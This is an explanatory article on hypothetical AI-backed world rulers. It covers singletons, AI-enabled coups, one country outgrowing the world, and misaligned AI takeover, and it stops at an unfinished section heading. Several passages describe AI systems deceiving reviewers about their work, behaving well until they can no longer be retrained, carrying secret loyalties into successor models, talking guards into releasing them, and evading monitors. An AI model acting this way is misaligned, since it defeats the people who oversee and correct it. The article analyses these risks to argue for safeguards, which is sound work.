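# Rule by a Superintelligent Global Sovereign: Total Control, Indifference to Human Affairs, and Lock-in

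## What is a superintelligent global sovereign?

A superintelligent global sovereign is a hypothetical ruler of the whole world whose power rests on artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human. No rival would have the means to overthrow it. The ruler might be a person or small group commanding obedient AI systems, or the AI itself. The idea combines two older concepts, the superintelligence and the singleton, which have since spread from academic philosophy into public petitions and the published policies of at least one AI company.

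### Superintelligence and alignment

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), which describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include not only science but also social skills and general wisdom, which matter a good deal for political power. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would run on (one computer, a network of them, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it would have any conscious experience. Companies and the scientific community fall outside the definition. Scientists can collectively do things that no individual could, but as a group they are far worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

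The most demanding requirement for a superintelligence is breadth, because it must outperform the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is superhuman at chess but isn't a superintelligence. A system that could design a better vaccine than the best virologists and negotiate its price better than the best lawyers would be much closer. A large group of AI systems working together would also count if the group as a whole met this standard. Many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with 71,390 signatures whose organisers want to show how many people oppose a rush towards it.

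An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what the people directing it intend, and misaligned if it does not. A system can become misaligned without anyone wanting it to. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes one way this could happen, in which trainers increasingly reward superhuman systems for tricking them about how well a job went. Suppose engineers train a system to repair software and reward it whenever a reviewer approves the repair. A botched fix with a convincing report earns the same reward as a real fix, and the reviewer becomes less able to tell the two apart as the system gets better at writing convincing reports. The engineers may end up with a system that pursues approval instead of working software. Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance for its Claude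 models that current models may pick up mistaken beliefs or flawed values in training, possibly without being aware of it.

An aligned system is not necessarily a good one, because a system that faithfully does what a tyrant intends is aligned. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly to mean how far a system satisfies what humans want, and applies it to economies and states as well as AI systems. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing who would rule, because it separates obedience from goodness.

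### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It must also be able to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It may seldom use these powers.

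World government is the obvious example of a singleton, but a government of the entire Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton also need not be a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. The oddest is a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people keep it, and can detect and punish cheats, joining benefits even people who don't believe in it, so everybody joins. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, the world has a singleton without a ruler. One may doubt that a code is a "decision-making agency", and Bostrom counts it as one only by reading "agency" very broadly.

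These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, in which many parties acting separately bring about a result that all of them would rather avoid, but they may govern in different ways. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent people and groups, and its inhabitants could elect its leaders. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanagement and a tendency to expand their powers.

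A global sovereign is a singleton whose power rests on superintelligence. This definition excludes the moral code and a world republic that governs only through ordinary officials and police.

### Good singletons and bad ones

A singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom argues for one on the grounds that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems. Arms races are the clearest example. They are expensive even when they end without a war, and with future weapons they could end in extinction. Another is a race to colonise space. Bostrom relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which competing colonisers use up the resources that all of them would otherwise share. Third, competition may favour the evolution of traits that lead to terrible outcomes, and a singleton could change which traits succeed.

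The remaining item on the list is extreme inequality. A state, an elite group or one individual might gain a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and use it to harm or dispossess everyone else. Bostrom notes that whoever gains the lead might become a singleton in this way. His remedy is a singleton that people set up beforehand on fairer terms, so the benefit depends heavily on who founds it and when.

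The main risk of a singleton is that if it turns bad, the whole civilisation does. A badly run country has neighbours that may overtake it economically or invade it. Some of its people may leave. Foreign inventions still reach it, and the sight of a better life abroad can inspire reformers at home. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) gives examples of both military defeat and foreign influence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, and the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. A singleton has no neighbours to defeat it or show its people an alternative. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies going inside its borders to reduce the danger, which is sensible, but a bad one has no reason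 to do the same.

Bostrom lists advantages of a singleton, but Anthropic's guidance favours a balance of power. The company says it would be reasonably optimistic about a world with highly advanced technology and a balance of power roughly like today's. It would rather start there than risk a more centralised path, even one based on values that sound appealing now, partly because nobody can be sure what is beneficial in the long run. The disagreement depends on whether independent powers with such technology could keep the peace among themselves. If they could, most of the argument for a singleton would no longer apply, but if not, a balance of power may last only until war breaks out or one power prevails over the others.

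### Will there be one?

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question and thinks it more likely true than not. He argues that people have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and then international bodies, and that continuing this trend would lead to a single unit. Some technologies might make a singleton more likely, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could use that lead to stop anyone else catching up. The world might also form a singleton more willingly, as coordination problems grow more pressing or after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations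 were formed after world wars.

He offers two considerations against this. Wider use of cryptography could make strongly centralised control harder, because a ruler cannot easily police communications it cannot read. And if the harms of a singleton would outweigh its benefits, people may see this and resist.

The historical argument is the weakest of these. The League and the UN show that catastrophe produces institutions, but neither body ever had the first of the two powers, and the long growth of political units doesn't show that the last few will merge. The hypothesis is also hard to refute by waiting, because "eventually" sets no deadline. It could still fail permanently, as in a future Forethought describes where many independent groups send colonists into space in different directions, after which global coordination may never again be feasible. The argument from a decisive lead doesn't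 depend on a trend, since it requires only one actor who gets far enough ahead and chooses to stay there.

### Who gives the orders

A superintelligent global sovereign could be human-directed or autonomous. In a human-directed sovereign, the AI systems obey one person or a small group. An autonomous AI sovereign pursues its own goals and answers to no human.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) describes two similar ways that superhuman AI could lead to a seizure of power. A misaligned, power-seeking AI could seize power for itself, or an AI controlled by a small group could seize it for them. The paper focuses mostly on the seizure of a single country, but suggests that similar dynamics could lead to control of the world, perhaps starting with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. The danger could therefore come from within the leading country, though people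 often picture it as foreign. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that superintelligence could enable lasting totalitarian rule, and adds that an American monopoly on it could empower dictators inside the United States. Anthropic counts a takeover by AIs, or by a group of humans that could include its own employees or the company itself, among the worst catastrophes it can think of.

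The distinction matters because solving alignment would prevent a misaligned AI from seizing power for itself, but would also give a would-be dictator AIs that never refuse orders. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates the chance that a very small group ends up controlling humanity's future, assuming that someone has solved alignment. Without that assumption, a group that used superintelligence to conquer the world might end up with the AI in control instead.

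An autonomous sovereign could also arise without misalignment. People might deliberately build an AI with goals they approve of and give it final authority. The "friendly superintelligent machine" among Bostrom's examples could be such a sovereign. "AI takeover" is a narrower term because it means that misaligned systems seize effectively all power. It can also be unclear whether a human or an AI rules. A dictator who cannot check the advice of a system far cleverer than any human adviser is in command only while the system is aligned, and may be slow to discover if it isn't.

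### Disempowerment, extinction and lock-in

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of influence over its own future, whether or not people survive and live well. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) calls this "disenfranchisement" and distinguishes it from two other losses. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. Domination is subjection to an illegitimate power. On the account Bales takes from Philip Pettit, such a power dominates people if it could interfere at will, even if it never does. A basketball coach has a great deal of power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent to that power and gain from it.

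On Bales's definition, a world dictator would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. But Bales accepts that a group that used AI to seize power would disempower everyone else. "Disempower" is the broader term, and it fits both kinds of sovereign.

People can be disempowered and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment in which people keep considerable wealth, through owning capital or through state payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In the "absolute" form, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy. Neither form requires anyone to seize power, because ordinary competition could gradually push humans aside. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction and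 treat it as compatible with survival and prosperity. They call disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it.

Permanent rule would involve lock-in, which Forethought defines as an event after which some important feature of the long-term future, previously open, has few likely outcomes left. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in by whether anyone could still change things, but Forethought objects that this depends on whose abilities one counts. For example, if a ruler builds guardians that could change the constitution but will never want to, it is unclear whether change is possible. Forethought's definition avoids this problem by using how predictable the future is, though Forethought admits that it counts both a rash decision that nobody can undo and a wise one that nobody wants to undo as lock-in. Forethought also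 argues that advanced AI would make lock-in lasting millions of years feasible.

Extinction brings the other two with it, but they can occur without extinction and without each other:

| Case | Do people survive? | Do people shape their future? | Is there lock-in? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A catastrophe kills everyone | No | No | Yes |
| Humanity secures basic rights for good and leaves the rest open | Yes | Yes | Yes, of those rights |
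| AI systems run everything for comfortable people, who could still take back control | Yes | No, for now | No |
| The same, after the last way back has closed | Yes | No | Yes |

A global sovereign could produce any row of this table. It would have the means to direct every part of human life, down to work, speech and belief. The same means would let it ignore people entirely unless they threatened its power or used something its goals required. People it ignored would still live under domination, since it could start controlling them whenever it liked. Its power alone does not determine whether it would control everything or leave people alone.

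## What kinds of rule could it produce?

Most of the possibilities differ in how much the sovereign cares how humans live and how much it interferes with them. The first does not determine the second. A devoted sovereign may conclude that people do best without help, while one with no interest in people may still destroy their city because it wants the land.

"Caring" here means having preferences about how people live, whether or not those preferences are good for them. A dictator who wants every citizen at the weekly rally cares in this sense, and so does one who wants every child to learn to read. Interfering means using power to change what people do or what becomes of them. The extreme answers give four corners:

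| | Interferes a great deal | Mostly holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cares how people live | The tyrant and the benevolent dictator | The hidden protector |
| Doesn't care how people live | The power that clears people out of the way | Indifference proper |

Both answers are matters of degree, so a ruler can fall anywhere between the corners. In principle, either a human-directed sovereign or an autonomous one could occupy any corner.

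Many of the standard examples come from the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve futures for humanity. Conn (2017) summarises them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose president is Tegmark. In seven of the twelve, somebody rules, confines or gets rid of somebody else. The other five are two utopias in which humans and machines share the world peacefully (one with private property and one without), a future in which AIs replace humanity so gracefully that people regard them as worthy descendants, a return to something like Amish life, and a catastrophe that wipes out humanity before anyone builds a superintelligence.

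### Rulers who care and interfere

In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people think this is good. The AI has ended disease, poverty and crime, and has divided the Earth into sectors that make their own laws. A religious person can live in a sector that strictly enforces the rules of that religion, while someone else can spend the week studying physics in the knowledge sector and the weekend in the hedonistic one. In every sector, the AI bans harming others, making weapons, evading surveillance and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Some people are still unhappy because they resent the surveillance, want more children than the AI allows, or find their lives hollow. Humans also have no say in where humanity as a whole is going.

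This dictator makes few universal rules and enforces them almost perfectly, whereas a totalitarian ruler would make many, covering work, speech and belief as well as weapons. Both might need the same surveillance, so the amount of surveillance is a poor guide to how much of life a ruler tries to direct.

Counting rules isn't a reliable measure either. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists subtler ways a superintelligence could get what it wanted from people, including happy pills, manipulation and "re-education". A ruler could drug people into contentment without forbidding them anything. The same paper treats any explicit limit on human freedom as a weaker version of slavery, which seems too broad, since it would include speed limits.

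The "zookeeper" is harder to classify. This all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. It evidently wants humans to exist but doesn't seem to care whether they are happy, much as a collector might want a tiger alive and on display.

In the "enslaved god" scenario, humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce unimaginable technology and wealth, for good or ill depending on who the controllers are. If the controllers also rule the world, this is a human-directed sovereign, and it could fall anywhere on the map. The scenario therefore covers both well-meaning controllers and a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence, a figure who worries many people but has no separate scenario among the twelve.

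The tyrant and the benevolent dictator also share a corner of the map, although most people would much prefer to live under the benevolent dictator. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) separates them using Aristotle's *Politics*, which sorts regimes by how many people rule and for whose benefit. One person ruling for the common good is a monarch or philosopher king, and one ruling for private benefit is a tyrant. Rule by a few is aristocracy in its good form and oligarchy in its bad form. Rule by many is a "polity" when it serves everyone and mob rule when it breaks down.

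Inoue applies these six types to three futures. A singleton is rule by one. Several competing states or companies, each with its own superintelligence, would be rule by a few, and probably an oligarchy, because Inoue considers lasting cooperation among them highly improbable. Rule by many would come from a network of AIs, people and companies that all depend on one another. Inoue finds this future the most promising because an AI whose goals depend on the network has a strong reason to keep it stable.

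According to Inoue, the singleton will be a philosopher king if alignment succeeds, and the result will be tyranny or an existential catastrophe if it fails. But successful alignment could also produce a tyranny, because Inoue's singleton may be an AI or the organisation that controls it, and the AI could be aligned with a selfish organisation. Inoue also writes that even an aligned singleton would not, in principle, take the welfare of others into account, which is hard to square with calling it a philosopher king.

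The Aristotelian scheme usefully adds the question of whose benefit the ruler serves, and it allows for worlds with several rulers, but it doesn't classify rulers by how much they interfere. Inoue's abstract mentions cooperative, dominant and indifferent behaviour, but the paper never develops an indifferent type, and none of the six regimes would suit one. An AI that ignores people isn't a tyrant in Aristotle's sense, because it doesn't exploit them, and calling it one would group it with a police state that reads everyone's letters.

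### Rulers who stay out of sight

Tegmark's "protector god" is an AI that knows and can do essentially everything. It maximises human happiness, but intervenes only in ways that let people go on feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. This is the usual example of a ruler who cares and holds back, but it's an imperfect one, because the AI can interfere a great deal while preserving the feeling of control. It could jam a murderer's gun, nudge a promising student towards medicine and lose the paperwork for an unsafe dam without anyone noticing, and the people involved would have had very little control over what happened.

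The almost undetectable machine singleton that Bostrom describes would do much less. It would only enforce certain background conditions, for example to guarantee security or carry out some other minimal task of government. Suppose it enforced a ban on building weapons capable of destroying a city. People would trade, marry, hold elections and publish physics papers as they do now. But anyone who tried to build such a weapon would fail, perhaps because of broken equipment and cancelled deliveries that looked like bad luck.

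Bostrom leaves open whether this machine cares about the people living under it. It might be a guardian that thinks people flourish when they run their own affairs, or its only goal might be to prevent threats. Bostrom suggests it might even use evolutionary algorithms (methods that generate many variants and keep the more successful ones) to make the society under it more diverse. It would do this only if diversity helped it reach its goals, so people could not infer its motives from the diversity around them.

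A plague might make it easier to tell the two apart, because the guardian would presumably find a discreet way to stop it, while a machine concerned only with its own security would let it run unless the disease threatened something the machine needed. Bostrom claims only that such rule is possible, and gives no reason to expect that an actual superintelligence would govern so lightly.

Tegmark's "gatekeeper" comes close to a worked example. Its builders give it the goal of interfering as little as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. Conn adds that the world fills up with helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, that human-machine cyborgs exist, and that technological progress stops for good. Ending technological progress is a large loss from a single rule. The gatekeeper would block a researcher whose cure for a disease needed a more capable AI,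 however little it cared about medicine. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has advocated a "Nanny AI" with a broader role. It would also help keep humans from destroying themselves, for instance by slowing technological change until society had time to adapt.

In the scenario that Tegmark calls "1984", humans do the gatekeeping themselves, through a surveillance state that permanently prevents superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. Preventing superintelligence is part of the state's purpose, though readers may assume from the name that it is a dictatorship that runs on one. The state could be a singleton if it covered the whole world, but it would not be a global sovereign in the sense used here. The scenario is awkward for anyone who wants to avoid rule by AI above all else, because its people could be watched as closely as the subjects of a machine, without any of the cures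 or the wealth.

### Rulers who don't care

In a radio interview, Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), Tegmark asked the host, Ira Flatow, whether he went out of his way to stomp on ants. Flatow said he didn't. Tegmark then asked him to imagine running a hydroelectric project that would produce clean energy, and noticing an anthill in the area just before flooding it. Flatow answered that he could rescue the ants, and that he would think twice about the flooding to begin with. Tegmark wanted to show that a more intelligent being can do terrible harm without malice if it is competent and its goals differ from those of whoever is in the way. Flatow's reluctance also shows how much even a slight concern for the ants could change the outcome.

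The example covers both of the map's bottom corners. The engineer has the same attitude to all the ants, but those in the valley lose everything, while those on the next hill never find out that there was an engineer. Each anthill's fate depends on where the water goes. Similarly, a sovereign that didn't care about people could end up in either corner, depending on whether its projects affected them.

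Tegmark's "conquerors" scenario is the extreme case of clearing people out of the way. The AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they don't even understand. How it treats people would depend on its motive. Disarming them might be enough to end a threat, but if the AI objects to the food, land and energy they use, even harmless people are in the way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects something like this from any superintelligence that escapes human control. Its members say that nobody can predict exactly what would happen, but they tend to forecast an outcome incompatible with human life. These positions are consistent, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. If they are right, there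 are almost no cases in which a superintelligent ruler would be merely indifferent to people.

An uncaring ruler might also interfere because people are useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a misaligned superintelligence that is stronger than humans and wants to acquire things, and compares the weak under it to serfs who paid tribute to feudal lords. A lord may not care how his serfs live as long as they deliver the grain, but unlike the conquerors, he needs them alive and working. The comparison holds only while humans produce something that the superintelligence's own machines can't produce using fewer resources, which may not last long.

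A sovereign would be indifferent in the strict sense if people were neither useful to it nor in its way. None of the twelve scenarios quite describes this. The gatekeeper comes closest, but it holds back because its builders told it to. Under an indifferent sovereign, people might go on farming, voting and fighting small wars while it built something enormous in the asteroid belt. They would have to cope with plagues and famines on their own. The sovereign might be able to cure every cancer on Earth with little effort, but it wouldn't, because human illness would not matter to it.

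### What people say they would prefer

The Future of Life Institute invited readers of Tegmark's book, and anyone else interested, to choose among the twelve scenarios. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports on the first 14,866 respondents. The survey also asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Tegmark published the preferences as charts, to be updated as more answers came in, and did not give percentages or identify the most popular scenario in the accompanying text.

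Even a large lead for one option would be weak evidence of what the public wants, because the respondents chose to take part. People who fill in a survey about superintelligence are likely to be unusually interested in it, and they may differ from everyone else in other ways that matter. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of 2,000 Americans, suggests how this could skew the results. Overall, 31% supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and 27% opposed it. Support was higher among men, people with family incomes above $100,000 and people with programming experience. If the book's readers were disproportionately well-paid male programmers, which seems plausible, the poll would make superintelligence look more popular than it was. Having nearly 15,000 respondents doesn't correct this, since a bigger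 sample of the same kind of reader has the same bias.

The scenarios' names also bias people's choices. Few people will consider "1984" or "enslaved god" with an open mind, while "protector god" is a rather comforting name for an AI that secretly manages everyone's life.

In a national US poll, which avoids the problem of self-selection, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The institute released the figure alongside a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, so the exact wording of the question is worth checking. The result also doesn't show whether respondents think a benevolent dictator would be better than a gatekeeper.

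### How a sovereign could move across the map

A sovereign can move from one side of the map to the other without caring any more or less about how people live. Suppose that a dictator or an AI has just gained a decisive lead, but other countries still have nuclear weapons and large data centres. The new sovereign might seize the data centres, monitor every laboratory, censor calls for resistance and lock up anyone capable of organising it. People would experience this as tyranny. Ten years later, the rival armies are gone and nobody else has the hardware to build a competitor. Most of the old measures now take effort and achieve nothing, so the sovereign drops them and keeps only a ban on advanced AI research.

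Bostrom notes that a leader holding its rivals back might concentrate on the technologies essential to its own security. If security is all it wants, it has no need to restrict poetry, or even most of science, once it controls those technologies. A ruler's conduct during the takeover may therefore be a bad guide to its conduct afterwards.

Security can also make a ruler harsher. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* begins with a superintelligence that humans can't punish but that must compete with rivals for what humans produce, then turns to a world in which humans are trapped. While rivals exist, a ruler that takes too much from people may lose their output to a rival that takes less. That restraint disappears with the last rival. A ruler that oppressed people out of fear may therefore relax once it wins, but one that treated them well only because it had competitors may stop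 doing so.

People's position can also change because the ruler changes. The people in charge of an "enslaved god" have to keep it confined, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to talk a guard into letting it out or find a physical escape route that nobody foresaw. If it escapes, its former controllers become subjects like everyone else, and their plans for humanity, kind or cruel, no longer matter. An AI that had been running hospitals on their orders might close them the next day, or keep them open for years while it still needed people to believe that the controllers were in charge.

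## How could one ruler come to control the whole world?

The largest empires in history left most of the world's people outside their borders, so a global sovereign would need a means of expansion that no emperor had. Writers on the subject describe several possible routes. A small group could use AI to seize a state, or a state could grow so strong that no other could resist it. Misaligned AI systems could take power for themselves, or governments could create a sovereign deliberately. A coup would not be enough by itself, because whoever seized a country would still have to deal with all the others, but it may make the remaining steps possible.

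### Seizing a state

Coups have always needed many people's cooperation. A president who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to surround the building, officials to keep paying the soldiers, and workers who don't go on strike. Any of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on this cooperation, which spreads power through society. They argue that AI able to outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence would weaken this protection against coups in three ways, even in established democracies. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the AI projects themselves.

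The simplest way is for an institution to replace its staff with AI systems loyal to one person. This is most dangerous in an army, because robots that fully replaced soldiers would also replace the people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think that competition could rush them, and that a powerful head of state could press for systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Even without robots, a leader might be able to use obedient AI systems in the civil service for surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents until elections stopped mattering. After the coup, machines could do the work of anyone who went on strike, and eventually the work of the plotters' own supporters.

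Secret loyalties are harder to spot. An AI system with a secret loyalty seems to serve the law and the public while working for somebody else. In one of the paper's examples, a military robot passes its security tests, then takes part in a coup after the army deploys it. Human agents have to be recruited one at a time, but a whole AI workforce can descend from a few compromised systems. A chief executive whose staff were mostly obedient AIs could order them to build the loyalty into the next model, which would then build it into the model after that, without any other human knowing. Davidson and colleagues therefore think that leaders inside AI projects pose a greater risk of creating secret loyalties than government officials or foreign adversaries.

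A small group with exclusive access to a powerful AI system could use it to gain power even if the system had no hidden agenda. Suppose a company has a system far better at strategy, persuasion and hacking than anything on the market, and only five executives and two officials may use it. They could use its advice to outmanoeuvre courts, rivals and newspapers for years, gradually gaining power before they did anything that looked like a coup.

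The proposed safeguards match these dangers fairly closely. AI projects should design and enforce rules against misuse, so that a military system would refuse an order to arrest the legislature, no matter who gave it. They should audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI and watch the leading projects more closely. They should also buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so a plotter would have to corrupt several companies instead of one.

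Many of these safeguards rely on the people who might stage the coup. A chief executive can't credibly audit the company for loyalty to its chief executive, so the audits need outsiders who can see how the company trains its models. Buying AI systems from several suppliers is a good defence against a secret loyalty in one of them, but a head of state can openly give all the systems the same unlawful order, and then having several suppliers helps only if some of the systems refuse. Sharing access to the systems is also risky, because a system that is superhuman at hacking is dangerous in anybody's hands. A legislature and a supreme court might be given access without giving it to the public.

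The danger would probably grow gradually as robots replaced soldiers. An army that was half robots would still contain thousands of people who could refuse orders, but a plotter would need the support of far fewer people than in an all-human army. This gives governments some time to act, provided they write the rules before armies start using robots.

### From one state to the world

A group that controlled one country would still need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (Bostrom 2014, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The obvious kind is military. If AI took over AI research and compressed several years of progress into a few months, a country six months behind might face weapons that its own engineers would have needed a decade to invent. But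 the attacker would have to be extremely confident in those weapons, because a single missile submarine that survived could destroy several cities.

Forethought's explicitly speculative essay explores how the leading country in AI could gain this advantage by growing until everyone else is economically irrelevant, without fighting anyone or breaking international norms.

Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, roughly the current American share. For the country to reach 90%, the ratio of its output to everyone else's has to rise from 1:3 to 9:1, a 27-fold increase. If the country grows at a yearly rate *g* and the rest of the world at *h*, the ratio rises by a factor of (1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*) each year, so reaching 90% takes ln 27 ÷ ln[(1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)] years. If the country grows 30% a year and the rest of the world grows 10%, the yearly factor is about 1.18, and the country passes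 half of world output in the seventh year and 90% in the twentieth.

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3% | 57 | 171 |
| 30% | 25% | 28 | 84 |
| 30% | 10% | 6.6 | 20 |
| 100% | 10% | 1.8 | 5.5 |

Whether a leader becomes a global sovereign depends on how much faster it grows than everyone else and for how long, not just on how fast it grows. A leader growing at 30% a year, faster than any large economy has sustained for long, would still need 84 years to become dominant if everyone else grew at 25%.

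Forethought expects the gap to widen by itself. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labour by building chips and robots, and that labour produces more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The essay models this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), in which *Y*₀ is the starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. In this model, an economy's growth rate is always *k* times its current output, so an economy with a head start keeps pulling away.

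Two blocs might start with 60% and 40% of world output, with *k* set so that they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. If those rates never changed, the larger bloc would need about 90 years to reach 90% of world output. Under the equation, it gets there in less than 16 years. By then its output has grown sixteenfold, while the smaller bloc's hasn't quite tripled. About a year later the equation gives an infinite output, so it can only describe growth until the economy reaches physical limits. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

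By the same equation, a leading country with only 25% of world output falls behind if the other countries trade freely with one another, because they then grow like a single economy with 75%. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, before its size helps it. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could also get there alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. (This multiplies the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, 1:3, by eight, which gives 8:3, or 73%.) One historical case is weak evidence for that figure, although it shows that a technological lead can change a country's share a great deal.

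No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on steps done in many different countries, and a leader that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what its suppliers know. Forethought imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, and if its economy later doubled every year, or even every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss. The leader might never have to stop trading, because being able to do so would let it demand terms of trade that keep it pulling ahead.

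Copying is a much more serious obstacle. Followers can imitate the leader's discoveries, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a single graph of how performance improved as the model did more computing, made similar systems much easier for others to build. Followers can also train on the answers of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort, and is unsure whether any country would make one.

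A coup could give a country the coordination it needs to outgrow the rest of the world. A democracy would struggle to impoverish its exporters and exclude friendly countries for the sake of world dominance, but a small group that ran the government and the economy through obedient AIs could do both by decree. Preventing coups therefore also helps prevent one country from outgrowing the rest, at least where that country would otherwise be too divided to try.

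A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* goes further, arguing that with a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation could outgrow everyone if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. The reader reasons that once AIs do the research, no human will know the important secrets, so foreign spies will have nobody to recruit, and that a more advanced country would find cyberattacks easier to repel. This is a good reply to the worry about leaks, but it doesn't address exported robots, which customers can dismantle. Small nations also depend most on trade and are least able to withstand an attack.

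A technological lead can fade when the leader runs out of things to invent, but Forethought suggests that space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the solar system while it was ahead would still hold most of the available resources after its rivals caught up in technology. A country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the resources if countries claimed space in proportion to their economies, but it might get more than 99% if the first to arrive could take everything. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing how to divide space before anyone can claim all of it.

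A company would find all this harder. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which Forethought values at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, roughly Forethought's earlier estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, assuming AI would by then have greatly improved its own software, but still considers the outcome unlikely.

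### Takeover by misaligned AI

An AI could take over without any human planning it. Training might leave a system with goals that nobody chose, and more money, computers and security would help it achieve almost any of them. If it understood its situation, it would behave well while people could still retrain it. People would then trust it with more responsibility, perhaps for running laboratories, power grids or weapons. Eventually it might be able to win a conflict with humans, or people might depend on it too heavily to switch it off, and it could then stop obeying them.

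The handover could be quick if AI systems take over the design of their successors, which the British government calls recursive self-improvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) warns that AI development could soon involve little or no human participation. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems. They may still work, but without proof developers are relying on trial and error, and they might not be able to correct the first serious error.

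For an AI system to take control of the world, monitors would have to miss its real goals, and other AI systems, possibly trained by different companies, would have to join it, lose to it or fail to notice. It would also need people to repair its hardware until robots could do it. The main safeguards are better alignment, independent testing, and arrangements that let people detect a problem and step in. Audits for secret loyalties would also help, because an auditor can look for a hidden agenda without knowing whether a chief executive planted it or training produced it by accident.

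### A sovereign by agreement

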